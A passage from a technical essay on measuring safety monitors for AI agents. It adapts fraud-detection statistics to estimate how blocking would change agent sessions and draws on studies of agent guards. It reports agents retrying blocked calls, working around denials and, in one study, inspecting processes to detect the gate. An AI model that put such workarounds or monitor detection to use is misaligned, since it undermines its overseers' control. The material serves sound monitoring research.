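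Precision is therefore about 80%. Each payment that went through represents 20, so blocking all 100,000 would stop about 80,000 frauds and 20,000 legitimate payments. Recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The weight of 20 is an inverse-probability weight like those in the audit sample, except that here payments are randomly chosen to go through rather than to be reviewed.

A uniform 5% isn't the best use of the losses, because the team learns little from letting through payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore makes the chance fall as the score rises. For each payment, the system records the score, the chance of going through, what it would normally have done and what it actually did. In Manapat's small example, four payments go through and one stays blocked:

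| Score | Chance of going through | Outcome | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.30 | Unknown, because it stayed blocked | None |
| 65 | 0.20 | Fraud | 5 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Legitimate | 4 |

At a threshold of 50, the payments above it have a total weight of 5 + 4 = 9. Fraud accounts for 5 of that, so precision is 5/9, or 56%. Fraud has a total weight of 6 across the table, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. The team can use the same rows for other thresholds. At 40, precision is 6/10 and recall is 6/6. At 62, precision is 5/5 and recall is still 5/6.

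Four payments are far too few for a real estimate, but estimates from a large log can also be unstable. When Stripe plotted precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the estimates jumped sharply whenever a heavily weighted payment entered or left the window. A payment with a score of 100, for example, might have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through, which would give it a weight of 10,000. Manapat recommends choosing a less steep curve if the data are too sparse, and resampling the rows to measure the uncertainty.

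### Off-policy evaluation with one decision

Stripe's method is a form of off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. The logging rule, which made the decisions in the data, allows every payment that scores 50 or less and a random share of the rest. The target rule is the one the team wants to evaluate, such as blocking everything above 62. Stripe's method is the one-step version of off-policy evaluation, which assumes that each case involves a single decision and doesn't affect the next case.

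Off-policy evaluation normally requires positivity, meaning the logging rule had some chance of taking every decision the target rule would take. Fraud teams also need labels, and only payments that go through get them, so a payment the target rule would block must have had some chance of going through. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely realistic, because decision-makers never let the most obvious cases through.

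According to Adyen's *Control traffic*, the payments company deliberately settles a very small random share of payments regardless of their risk result. It excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments that follow several refusals in a row and payments from high-risk countries. These exclusions limit losses, but they also mean this control traffic can't show how often the filter wrongly blocks large payments.

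Suppose that the team wants to know how many of the payments that a target rule would block are fraudulent. Write y for the outcome, with 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment, and p for the chance that the logging rule let the payment through. Write ŷ for a model's estimate of the probability of fraud. There are three common estimators, each summed over the payments that the target rule would block:

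**inverse-probability estimate = sum of y / p over those that went through**

**direct estimate = sum of ŷ over all of them**

**doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + sum of (y − ŷ) / p over those that went through**

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the observed outcomes. It has the same structure as prediction-powered inference, with a fraud model in place of the model judge. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, showed that its bias depends on the model's error multiplied by the error in the recorded probabilities, so the estimate is right on average if either error is zero.

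Manapat's 100,000 high-scoring payments, with 80,000 frauds, can illustrate this. Suppose that a model predicts fraud in 70% of them, and that a software fault may have let through 4% of the payments although the log records a 5% chance. The average estimates are:

| Estimator | Recorded chance is right | True chance was 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse-probability | 80,000 | 64,000 |
| Direct | 70,000 | 70,000 |
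| Doubly robust | 80,000 | 78,000 |

The inverse-probability estimate fails when the recorded chances are wrong, and it is very noisy when some of them are tiny. The direct estimate is less noisy but fails when the model is wrong. The model is likely to be wrong about blocked payments because it was trained mainly on payments that went through. The doubly robust estimate can fail when both the recorded chances and the model are wrong. For example, if the true chance had been 15%, the doubly robust estimate would average 100,000, which is further from the truth than the direct estimate.

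Dudík and colleagues tested the inverse-probability and doubly robust estimates on nine public datasets with known random choices. They found that both were unbiased and that the doubly robust estimate varied less. Its weights multiply only the model's errors rather than the whole outcome, so a good model leaves smaller errors to magnify.

None of these estimators can correct for payments that had no chance of being let through. If no payments of some kind went through, the inverse-probability estimate omits them and the doubly robust estimate relies entirely on the model for them. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) tests what a company can do without letting any blocked payments through. Tocker, who worked at Meta, wrote that control groups are expensive and that product or regulatory constraints often rule them out.

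In Tocker's simulations, the filter always blocked cases above a cutoff. Inverse-probability weighting estimated the fraud rate among blocked cases with a typical error of 13.5 percentage points. A direct model's typical error was 3.0 points when the model had the right form and 5.5 when it didn't. With the wrong form, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 72% of the time. The direct model was the better choice, but it had to extrapolate from allowed cases to blocked ones, and its intervals didn't fully account for the added uncertainty. The simulated filter also used no information that the model lacked, so hidden factors could make the errors larger in practice.

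### Where agents differ from payments

Fraud teams get labels from cardholders who dispute charges. These cardholders don't know the filter's score, and the labels eventually arrive without a reviewer judging the payment. The labels are incomplete because some people don't notice a fraudulent charge, but agent teams have no equivalent system. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, there may be no complaint.

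Reviewers of agent logs can often tell whether the user authorized a blocked command, because the log contains both the command and the user's request. Fraud is harder to label from records, because a payment made with a stolen card can look the same as one made by the card's owner. Tocker calls manual fraud labels "extremely noisy". An agent team that labels by authorization can estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of blocked actions, without letting any through. The team still can't see what damage a blocked action would have done or how the session would have continued.

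Zamir describes how fraud teams can also link a blocked payment to the customer's later good behavior, such as a successful purchase from the same device. Similar evidence may work for agents. If a user runs a blocked command by hand a few minutes later, that suggests the user wanted it, but like an approved permission prompt, it is weak evidence that the command was harmless.

The one-step assumption is also weaker for agents than for payments. Even for payments it is not quite true, because a fraudster may try the same card ten times, so Manapat recommends allowing or blocking all the attempts in a checkout session together. An agent's actions depend much more on earlier results, since each command can change the files, permissions and messages it works with next. An estimator that treats each flagged action as a separate case can describe those actions, but not how the sessions would go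 if the monitor blocked them.

### What it costs to let actions through

Letting a would-be block through has a cost that the team can estimate in advance. For each flagged action, let p be its chance of running, q the probability that it is harmful and L the average loss if it is. Compared with blocking everything flagged, the expected extra harm is:

**expected harm = sum of p × q × L over the flagged actions**

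Manapat suggests that a company might budget $10,000 a month for fraud that it lets through for evaluation. If 80% of the 100,000 high-scoring payments are fraudulent and each fraud costs $50, letting through 5% of the payments would allow 4,000 frauds and cost $200,000. The $10,000 budget would cover 200 frauds, or about 250 payments, which is still enough to estimate precision as 80% plus or minus about 5 percentage points.

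The same calculation can give a very different answer for agents. In the earlier million-action example, the monitor flagged 5,000 actions, of which about 1,000 were harmful. If each flagged action had a 5% chance of running, about 50 harmful ones would run. At $100 each to repair, the expected harm would be $5,000. But if one harmful action in 1,000 instead destroyed data worth $10 million, the expected harm would rise to about $505,000, nearly all of it from a roughly 5% chance of at least one such loss. An average over many months is a poor guide for a company that could not survive that loss.

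Log-only mode allows the most harm, because every p is 1. All 1,000 harmful actions run, compared with about 50 under the 5% rule. In return, the team gets a record in which no outcomes are missing because of blocking, which a fraud team with a live filter can only approximate. Manapat advises planning the evaluation before a model first goes live, and for agents that plan should specify which actions are too dangerous to run even in log-only mode.

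The team should give the remaining actions a lower chance of running where the loss would be higher. With a fixed limit on expected harm and a well-calibrated model, the doubly robust estimate is most precise when p, the chance of running, is proportional to the square root of (1 − q) / L, where q is the model's probability that the action is harmful and L is the loss if it is. If two actions are equally likely to be harmful but one would cause 100 times the loss, that one should run a tenth as often. The formula also lowers the chance for actions that are almost certainly harmful, as Manapat's curve does.

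Some actions, such as deleting a production database, will still have no chance of being allowed to run. Suppose the team always blocks 500 of the 5,000 flagged actions and lets a random share of the other 4,500 run. The weighted labels show that about 900 of the 4,500 are harmful and 3,600 are harmless. The team never observes outcomes for the 500, so all or none of them could be harmless. The number of wrongly blocked actions is therefore between 3,600 and 4,100, and precision is between 18% and 28%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. It gives bounds when hidden information may have influenced the decisions, and single estimates only under stronger assumptions, including that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

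The team could narrow the range by assuming that the 500 are at least as likely to be harmful as the others. At most 4,000 actions would then have been wrongly blocked, and precision would be at least 20%. The assumption is plausible if the team always blocks the highest-scoring actions. It is less plausible if the team chose the 500 because mistakes could do serious damage, since a routine database migration that the user requested can involve the same commands as a disastrous one. Reviewers can read the 500 commands and judge which ones the user authorized, but they will have no outcomes from similar actions to check their estimates of the damage the commands would have done.

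## Why the log stops predicting after the first block

An agent reacts to the result of its last action, so a session may go differently once the monitor blocks something. Until then, log-only mode and enforcement are the same for the agent, so a log-only record can still predict how a session with blocking would go up to the first block.

### The two settings match up to the first flag

At each step of a session, the agent chooses an action based on the history so far. The monitor flags the action or doesn't. If the action runs, its result joins the history. Suppose that a particular session has its first flag at action t. The probability of that exact session, up to and including the flag, is:

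**P(request) × [for each action before t: P(action | history) × P(no flag | history, action) × P(result | history, action)] × P(action t | history) × P(flag | history, action t)**

Unflagged actions run in both log-only mode and enforcement mode, so every factor before action t, the first flagged action, is the same in both. The agent then chooses action t from the same history, and the monitor judges it on the same input, so the products up to and including the flag are equal. The modes first differ in the next factor, the result of action t, which is real output in log-only mode and a denial under enforcement. If the monitor never flags anything, the products are equal for the whole session.

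The proof assumes that the agent, its instructions, its beliefs and its environment are the same in both settings. It also concerns proportions rather than individual sessions, because models usually choose their output partly at random, so two runs of the same request can differ.

*LEANGUARD* includes a fairly direct check on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The model always chose its most likely next token, so each unguarded session should have matched its guarded counterpart exactly up to the first stopped call, and 82.8% of pairs did. The mismatches in the remaining pairs may come from small numerical differences in how a server runs a model, or from a real difference between the settings.

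If the monitor's scores are saved, the result holds for any threshold, because the analyst can find the first action in each session that scored above it. The result also holds for a new policy that logs alongside live ones, up to the first action that only the new policy would stop.

### An example with 10,000 sessions

Suppose a team logs 10,000 sessions. The monitor flags 900 actions in all, spread across 300 sessions. Reviewers read the first flagged action in each of those sessions and find that 90 are harmful and 210 are harmless. Blocking flagged actions would therefore affect about 3% of sessions, and about 70% of first blocks would be wrong. If sessions are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 2.7% to 3.3% and 65% to 75%, respectively.

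These figures depend on reviewing first flags separately. Suppose 360 of the 600 later flags mark harmful actions, perhaps because a few agents repeated the same mistake many times. Precision over all 900 flags is 50%, but 70% of first blocks would still be wrong.

The log doesn't show how many actions the monitor would block in total. The total would be 300 if each agent dropped the blocked action and then did nothing else that the monitor flags, and more than 900 if agents kept retrying. Auto mode's limit of 20 denials in a session would cap it at 6,000. The earlier audit's estimate of 4,000 wrongly blocked actions has the same weakness. It counts harmless flags in the log, and the number of wrong blocks could be lower or higher.

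A faulty rule in *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, shows how far the two counts can diverge. The rule would have blocked a retail agent's tools, including the two that authenticate customers, until the agent had authenticated the customer. The system repaired the rule before using it. In log-only mode, the faulty rule might have flagged one authentication call per session and nothing after it, since the call would have succeeded. Under enforcement, the agent could never have authenticated anyone, so its tools would have stayed blocked in every session. The team could still have caught the fault from the log, because nearly every session would have had a first flag and nearly all of those flags would have been wrong.

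When few sessions are flagged, the log gives useful bounds on the task completion rate under blocking. Suppose agents completed the task in 8,200 of the 9,700 unflagged sessions and 180 of the 300 flagged ones, or 83.8% overall. Blocking wouldn't change the unflagged sessions, so the completion rate would be between 82.0% (if every flagged session failed) and 85.0% (if every one succeeded). If 30% of sessions were flagged, the range would be 30 percentage points wide.

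### Harm before, at and after the first flag

The same split applies to harm. Suppose that an audit of the whole log finds 630 harmful actions, of which the monitor flagged 450:

| Where the harmful action occurred | In the log | Under enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a session with no flag | 110 | 110 |
| Before the first flag | 30 | 30 |
| At the first flag | 90 | 0 |
| After the first flag | 400 | Unknown |

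Blocking can't prevent the 140 harmful actions in the first two rows. It does stop the 90 in the third row, although an agent may then cause the same harm in another way. Write L for the number of harmful actions that would still run after a first block. Then:

**harmful actions prevented = 90 + 400 − L**

Blocking therefore prevents at most 490 harmful actions, or 78%. There is no lower limit without a further assumption, because agents could respond to denials with harmful workarounds that the monitor misses. If agents take no more harmful actions after a first block than the 400 in the log, blocking prevents at least 90, or 14%.

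The monitor's 450 harmful flags equal the number of harmful actions that enforcement would prevent only if L is 40, the number of harmful actions in the log that the monitor missed after a first flag. Blocking would then have to leave the total missed harm unchanged, with any new workarounds offset by harm that no longer occurs.

Counting harmful sessions rather than harmful actions gives both a lower and an upper limit on how many there would be under enforcement. Suppose that 80 unflagged sessions and 130 of the 300 flagged ones contain harm, and that in 20 of the flagged ones some harm came before the first flag. With blocking, at least 100 sessions would contain harm (the 80 unflagged ones and those 20), and at most 380 would, if all 300 flagged sessions did. That is between 110 fewer and 170 more than the 210 in the log, so we can't tell from the log alone whether blocking would reduce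 the number of harmful sessions.

### What can break the match

A blocking monitor makes the agent wait for each verdict, whereas a log-only monitor can run in the background. At five seconds per check, waiting adds about 17 minutes to a session of 200 actions. In that time, a login may expire, or the session may reach its time limit before the agent proposes the first action that the monitor would have flagged. The team can remove this difference between the two modes by making the agent wait in log-only mode too.

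Sessions that share files, accounts or budgets can also affect one another. If an agent deletes a shared branch in log-only mode, a colleague's agent may fail to find it an hour later and try something that the monitor flags. Under enforcement, the branch would still exist and the second session might have no flag. An analyst can treat sessions that share a repository as one long session, but the log then matches what would happen under enforcement only until the first flag in the whole group, which may come on the first morning in a busy repository.

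Verdicts that depend on earlier denials cause a similar problem. If the monitor considers only the current session, they don't matter before the first flag, because there have been no denials yet. But if the monitor is stricter with a user who had three denials yesterday, those denials affect today's first flag, and a log-only record contains no denials.

Verdicts can also depend on which earlier calls ran. In an airline case from *NOMOS*, a user confirmed a booking, but the first booking call failed because of a data-format error. The gate then blocked the agent's retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. A log-only run still matches an enforced run before the first flag, but its later flags are unreliable because they may depend on flagged actions that enforcement would have stopped.

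Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, put a gate between coding agents and a mock web service to block forbidden requests. Agents behind the gate made such requests in 5 of 90 steps. Without the gate, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. These rates aren't comparable, because a script error gave all the agents without a gate a different instructions file. In one test repository, the gate also removed a planted instruction from the service's reply, which changed the agent's input before any block. In three runs, the agent listed the machine's processes and could tell that the study used a gate, which matters if agents behave differently when they know that blocking is on.

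The five steps behind the gate contained 11 forbidden requests. Even in a perfectly matched study, Dhuri could have used the log-only runs to predict the five steps but not the 11 requests, because any request after the first block may be a response to that block.

### The same problem in SELinux

Linux administrators have long worked with a similar log from SELinux, a security system that controls which files and services each program may use. In permissive mode, SELinux logs the accesses its policy would deny but allows them anyway. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* warns that the messages can differ from those in enforcing mode, which blocks those accesses.

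In permissive mode, SELinux can log denials that would never occur under enforcement. If a program isn't allowed to read a directory, enforcing mode logs one denial and the program may stop. In permissive mode, the program continues to the files inside, and SELinux logs a denial for each one.

Permissive mode can log fewer denials than enforcing mode, because it reports only the first of a series of identical denials. In Rule's (2015) test on a web server, enforcing mode logged every denied file access, but permissive mode logged only the first for each combination of program type, file type and operation. When Rule repeated the test, even with different filenames, permissive mode logged nothing.

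The first-flag result would not hold for an agent log that suppresses a flag when an earlier session had the same one. The later session would appear to have no flag, so the team would underestimate the share of sessions that blocking would affect. The team should therefore remove duplicates only after the analysis.

Some log entries are missing because of bugs. In *SELinux logging problem* (BMK, 2018), a policy writer found a denial that appeared only in enforcing mode. Replying on the SELinux mailing list, Stephen Smalley traced this to a bug. On a fast first attempt to look up a file, the system marked the denial as logged before writing anything, so the slower second attempt didn't log it either.

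### What agents do after a denial

*LEANGUARD* provides some of the most detailed evidence on what happens after a block. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark with a simulated customer. Each model did every task once without a guard, once with a guard that blocked calls and returned only a notice that the call had not run, and once with a guard that also returned the violated rule and a hint.

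| | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran after the agent met the requirement | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call and another denial | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents often retried blocked actions. After denials without feedback, one of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts each. With feedback, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions. Across all five models, the guard blocked 27% fewer calls when it gave feedback. The two guarded settings differed only in the text of the denial. A log-only record contains no denials, so this difference could not have been predicted from it.

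Recoveries were rare partly because many denied calls had no acceptable version. Of the policy's 1,613 denials in the two settings, 344 were for actions that the agent had already done or that the policy didn't allow at all. In another 534, the agent needed to use a different tool. About three quarters of the recovered actions came from sessions in which the agent completed the task, while the agent completed the task in only about 35% of sessions that had a denial but no recovery. Some of that gap may be because agents can recover more easily in easier tasks.

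Only the bare denials clearly lowered overall task success compared with having no guard. With feedback, the effect varied by domain. Success fell by 7.9 percentage points in retail tasks but rose by about 2.5 points in both airline and telecom tasks.

The largest model completed 43 tasks only in the bare-denial condition and 30 only in the feedback condition, but chance could explain this gap. In 51 of those 73 tasks, neither run contained a denial. By the first-flag result, the text of a denial can't affect a session that never receives one, so the differences on those tasks must be chance. The other 22 tasks split 13 to 9, which is also consistent with chance.

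One early block can lead to many later ones. In the medical part of DTap, the guard blocked patient registration in every ordinary session, so the patient's record didn't exist when the agent tried the next steps. The guard blocked 36,511 calls in those sessions, and 14,293 of them fell into a category that includes calls on missing records. Task success fell from 45.9% to 0.3%. In log-only mode, the registration would have run, so no later calls would have been flagged because the patient's record was missing.

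Blocking an authorized call can also do very little harm. In *TACT-Bench*, the guard discussed earlier blocked 322 authorized calls in benign sessions. Of these, 175 passed later in the session after a step such as explicit confirmation, and 147 never passed. A log-only record can show that all 322 calls were authorized, but not which ones would eventually pass after being blocked. Counting the failures caused by blocking also requires a comparison with sessions run without the guard. Calls that never passed occurred in 100 of the failed sessions, but the guard raised total failures by only 83, from 91 to 174, so some of the 100 would probably have failed anyway.

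The number of repeated denials also depends on which restriction the agent hits. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on command-line tasks on machines that restricted network access, files and privileges. Trials that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials, compared with 1.4 privilege denials in trials that hit the privilege restriction. At those averages, the 300 flagged sessions in the example above would produce about 3,150 blocks if they all hit the network restriction, but 420 if they all hit the privilege restriction.

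Agents seldom gave up under the restrictions. On the tasks that remained solvable, the restrictions lowered the success rate from 72.5% to 65.1%. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs, but early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that the extra work came almost entirely from workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of tools from source code.

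Denials also affected the models differently. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its cost rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. A team therefore can't rely on one model's reaction to denials when interpreting another model's log. These agents received only ordinary system errors, and they might respond differently to a monitor that explains its denials.

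### Why 33 and 1,702 are compatible

*LEANGUARD* found at least 33 forbidden calls that ran and changed something in the unguarded sessions, while the guard stopped 1,702 calls. The two numbers measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that blocking made the agents misbehave far more often.

The total of 1,702 covers two guarded settings. It includes 556 repeated attempts at actions the guard had already denied, 72 technical faults, and 164 calls that broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Another 338 were attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation, which the replay of unguarded sessions couldn't check.

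Leaving out the faults and the stricter rules gives 1,466 calls, or 733 per setting. Also leaving out the calls without confirmation gives 1,128, or 564 per setting, although some of the calls without confirmation also broke other rules. The replay found a similar number of rule-breaking calls in the unguarded sessions, up to 588. Most of these were invalid or otherwise changed nothing, and only 33 ran and had an effect.

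Denials may have had an effect even though the totals are similar, because retries may have added blocks while other agents gave up on actions they would otherwise have taken. The 33 is also a lower limit, because some of the other changes that ran in the unguarded sessions may have lacked customer approval too. The guarded settings recorded approvals through a simulated confirmation screen, but the unguarded sessions had no such record. A team that plans to enforce a confirmation rule should therefore collect confirmations even in log-only mode, or it won't be able to tell which actions the rule would have stopped.

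## Measuring the effect of blocking by random assignment

A team has to block some actions to learn what happens after a block. If it blocks at random and records the probabilities, it can estimate how sessions would go under enforcement, and often under other blocking rules too. This design, called randomized enforcement, uses the same kind of weights as the fraud teams' method, but a session can contain many decisions, and each one affects what comes next.

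### Weighting a whole session

The probability of a session up to its first flag was a product of factors for the request, the agent, the monitor and the environment. To continue past a flag, the product needs one more factor for each action, the decision to block it or let it run:

**P(session) = P(request) × [for each action: P(action | history) × P(verdict | history, action) × P(block or run | history, action, verdict) × P(result | history, action, block or run)]**

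Suppose the team collected its sessions under a logging rule and wants to evaluate a target rule, and the two differ only in what they block. Given the same history, the agent is equally likely to propose each action under either rule. The monitor's verdicts and the environment's results also have the same probabilities. When the analyst divides a session's probability under the target rule by its probability under the logging rule, all of those factors cancel. Unflagged actions run under both rules, so their ratio is one. What remains is the session's weight:

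**weight = product over flagged actions of P(decision | target rule) / P(decision | logging rule)**

The average of weight × outcome over all logged sessions estimates the average outcome under the target rule. The outcome can be anything measured over the session, such as whether the task succeeded or how many harmful actions ran. The analyst doesn't need to know the agent's or the environment's probabilities, which nobody could calculate for a real system, because they cancel in the weight. They don't cancel if the agent behaves differently because it knows that blocking is random.

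If the logging rule is log-only mode and the target rule is full enforcement, the logging rule blocks with probability zero. The ratio for a block would then be one divided by zero, and no logged session contains a block to reweight. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, the 9,700 unflagged sessions each have a weight of one, and the 300 flagged sessions each have a weight of zero because they contain a flagged action that ran. The weights add up to 9,700, and the log has no sessions that show what would have happened in the other 300 under enforcement. Logging more sessions in this mode would not help, because none of them would contain a block.

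*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a finite ratio as a necessary condition for every method of this kind. Software often divides by the total weight instead of the number of sessions, which can hide the violation from an analyst. Here that would give a completion rate of 8,200 in 9,700, or 84.5%, which assumes that the flagged sessions would have been completed as often as the unflagged ones.

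### What each coin flip costs

If the team instead blocks each flagged action with a known probability, the weights are finite, but they multiply. For a session with three flags, they look like this:

| Chance of blocking each flag | Chance that all three are blocked | Weight for full enforcement if all three are blocked | Weight for log-only mode if all three run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
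| 50% | 1 in 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 90% | 73% | 1.4 | 1,000 |

A session in which some flagged actions were blocked and others ran has a weight of zero for both targets. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, describe the same problem in medicine. When a proposed treatment rule allows only one choice at each step, the estimate can use only patients whose doctors happened to make that choice every time. They tested several estimators on records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, who had up to 20 treatment decisions each. A treatment rule's true value had to lie between −100 and 100, but the basic weighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider.

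Analysts measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose that 300 sessions reach a flag and the team blocks each flag with probability one half. The number of flags in a session varies, as follows:

| Flags in the session if all are blocked | Sessions | Expected number with all flags blocked | Weight of each |
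| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 | 75 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.8 | 64 |

The effective sample size for full enforcement is about 21, out of 300 flagged sessions. The analyst should calculate it for flagged sessions alone, because including the 9,700 unflagged sessions would raise it to about 7,100 and hide how small it is for the flagged ones.

The effective sample size can be too optimistic even for flagged sessions. There is a 46% chance that none of the 50 six-flag sessions has every flag blocked. The calculated effective sample size would then be around 57, even though the estimate would omit a sixth of the flagged sessions. Adding up the weights would reveal the omission, because they would total about 250 instead of 300. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the formula rests on so many approximations that it is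 hard to defend as an estimate of the true loss. An estimate can be poor even when its effective sample size is high, though a low value is still a good reason for doubt.

The loss can be severe even with few decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients, with only two decision points per patient and six possible treatments. The effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21% of the patients, and Rhee rejected weighting. Doctors had chosen some treatments much more often than others. A team running its own trial can avoid this imbalance.

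For agents, the relevant length is the number of flags, because unflagged actions don't change the weight. If a fair coin flip decides whether to block each flagged action, a session of 200 actions with one flag has a weight of 2. But the agents that hit a network restriction in *Permission Denied* averaged 10.5 denials, and a session with ten separately randomized blocks would have a weight of 1,024.

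The first of two ways to shrink the weights is to flip the coin once for each distinct action and reuse the result if the agent repeats it. Three blocks of the same command then give a weight of 2 instead of 8. Agents in *LEANGUARD* often repeated blocked calls, so this would avoid many coin flips. Reusing the result also prevents an agent from getting a blocked command through by retrying it, which would never work under full enforcement.

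The other method, per-decision importance sampling, weights each outcome only by the decisions that came before it. Harm between the first block and the second can't depend on the second decision, so its weight includes only the first decision's ratio. Harm before the first flag has a weight of one, which agrees with the first-flag result. This method usually reduces the noise, but Liu and colleagues constructed small examples in which it increases the noise.

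### Assigning sessions or assigning flags

A team can avoid the multiplication by randomly assigning each session to a single mode, with half in log-only mode and half under enforcement. Every session then counts equally within its group, however many blocks it contains. The difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the effect of switching on enforcement, without requiring a model of the agent.

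Blocking can affect only sessions with at least one flag. The first flag is equally likely to occur in both groups, so the team can compare the flagged sessions in one group with those in the other. Suppose that 3% of sessions are flagged and that blocking lowers their completion rate from 60% to 50%. Over all sessions, completion falls by only 0.3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the team would need to run about 238,000 sessions per group if it analyzed all of them, but about 12,800 if it analyzed only the flagged ones.

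Advertisers use the same method. In *Ghost Ads*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) recorded when the control group would have seen an advertiser's ad, much as a log-only monitor records what it would have blocked. They cite an earlier experiment that did this by showing control users the publisher's own ads. Leaving out people who would never have seen the ad, and purchases made before the first ad, improved precision as much as increasing the sample by 110%.

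Johnson and colleagues also warn against comparing people who saw the same number of ads, because the first ad can change how many follow. Similarly, the first block can change how many flags follow, so an analyst shouldn't compare log-only and enforced sessions that each had three flags. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) recommends testing whether assignment affected who enters the comparison. Here, the share of sessions with a flag should be about the same in both groups. If it isn't, something about the monitor's mode changed the sessions before the first block. If sessions share a repository, the team should assign whole repositories. Precision then depends mainly on the number of repositories.

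The drawback of assigning sessions is that the trial compares only two rules. If enforcement prevents harm but causes many tasks to fail, the trial doesn't show whether blocking only deletions would have kept most of the benefit. Assigning each flag separately provides evidence about many such rules, because different sessions contain different combinations of blocked and allowed actions.

Health researchers call this a micro-randomized trial. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes HeartSteps, a phone app for sedentary adults. At each decision point, the app randomly suggested walking, suggested brief movements, or made no suggestion. Trials like this can randomize each person hundreds or thousands of times.

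Estimating the average effect of a single block requires reweighting only one coin flip, so the weights stay small. But the estimate assumes that the trial's coin flips continue afterwards. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that such an effect depends on the trial's own randomization rule. If the monitor blocks one deletion but lets half of the agent's later workarounds run, the block may look less useful than if the monitor stopped every workaround it flagged.

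A team deciding whether to switch on enforcement should therefore randomize by session, while a team still designing its rule has more reason to randomize by flag. A team can also do both in one trial, for example by running a third of sessions in log-only mode, a third under enforcement, and a third with a coin flip at each flag to decide whether to block.

### When an action is too dangerous to let run

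When a suggestion would be unsafe, HeartSteps-style trials don't randomize. If a person is driving, for example, the app sends nothing. Qian and colleagues explain that the data can then inform only future rules that keep the same restriction.

A team can treat dangerous agent actions in the same way, except that the safe default is to block them. If the monitor always blocks the deletion of a production database, both the logging rule and the target rule block it with probability one, so the ratio is one and the action doesn't change the weight. The trial can then compare rules for all other flags, but it can't estimate what would happen in log-only mode, and its estimate of the harm that enforcement prevents excludes harm from those deletions. The comparison of flagged sessions should also start from the first flagged action that the trial could have allowed, because earlier blocks are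 the same in both groups.

For actions that are risky but tolerable, the team can let them run with a lower probability. If flagged payments run 5% of the time, each blocked payment has a weight of about 1.05 in the estimate for full enforcement, and each payment that ran has a weight of 20 in the estimate for log-only mode. The low probability limits the harm and gives a precise estimate for full enforcement, which the team expects to use, but a poor one for log-only mode.

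### Choosing outcomes

A trial needs to measure both harm and lost work. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) ran an agent on the same 200 inputs in separate runs with a defense on and off. With the defense on, attack success fell from 16% to 0%, but task performance fell from 60% to 28%. This was not a randomized trial, but it shows that reporting only the attacks would be misleading. In tests of *AgentGuard* (2026), which gives a coding agent rules learned from earlier failures, reviewers found that 55 of 300 runs lost some harmless work.

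The analyst should also calculate each group's rate over all sessions assigned to it, or over all of those with a first flag, because the number of later flags is part of the outcome. In another comparison in *Influence Is Not Authority*, a defense blocked 86 of the 101 unauthorized calls it reviewed in one condition (85%) and 112 of 169 in the other (66%). But fewer unauthorized calls reached the review in the first condition, and the data didn't show that the defense blocked more of them overall.

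Harm must also be defined separately from the monitor's own rules. *LEANGUARD* used a model judge to look for executed calls that broke the benchmark's written policy, including requirements that the guard didn't enforce. The judge found such calls in 9.7% of episodes without a guard, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with feedback. These rates are better evidence than the absence of forbidden calls under the guard, which the guard guarantees by design. They are still approximate, because the judge was one of the models in the study and sometimes failed to account for evidence that the guard had checked. For example, it flagged 18 roaming activations that the guard had allowed because the line was abroad.

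Some outcomes take too long to observe or happen too rarely for a trial to measure. Health researchers distinguish near-term outcomes, such as physical activity after a suggestion, from the long-term outcomes they care about, such as heart health. A team running agents might measure whether the agent abandons a blocked action or tries a workaround within its next few steps. This gives a result for every randomized flag, but fewer workarounds don't prove that sessions end better. The main outcomes should still cover the whole session, such as whether at least one harmful action ran and whether the agent completed the task.

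### How large a trial for rare harm has to be

Suppose that the team wants to know whether enforcement reduces serious harm, such as lost data. In log-only mode, 2% of flagged sessions contain it, and the team hopes that enforcement would halve this to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sessions in each group is:

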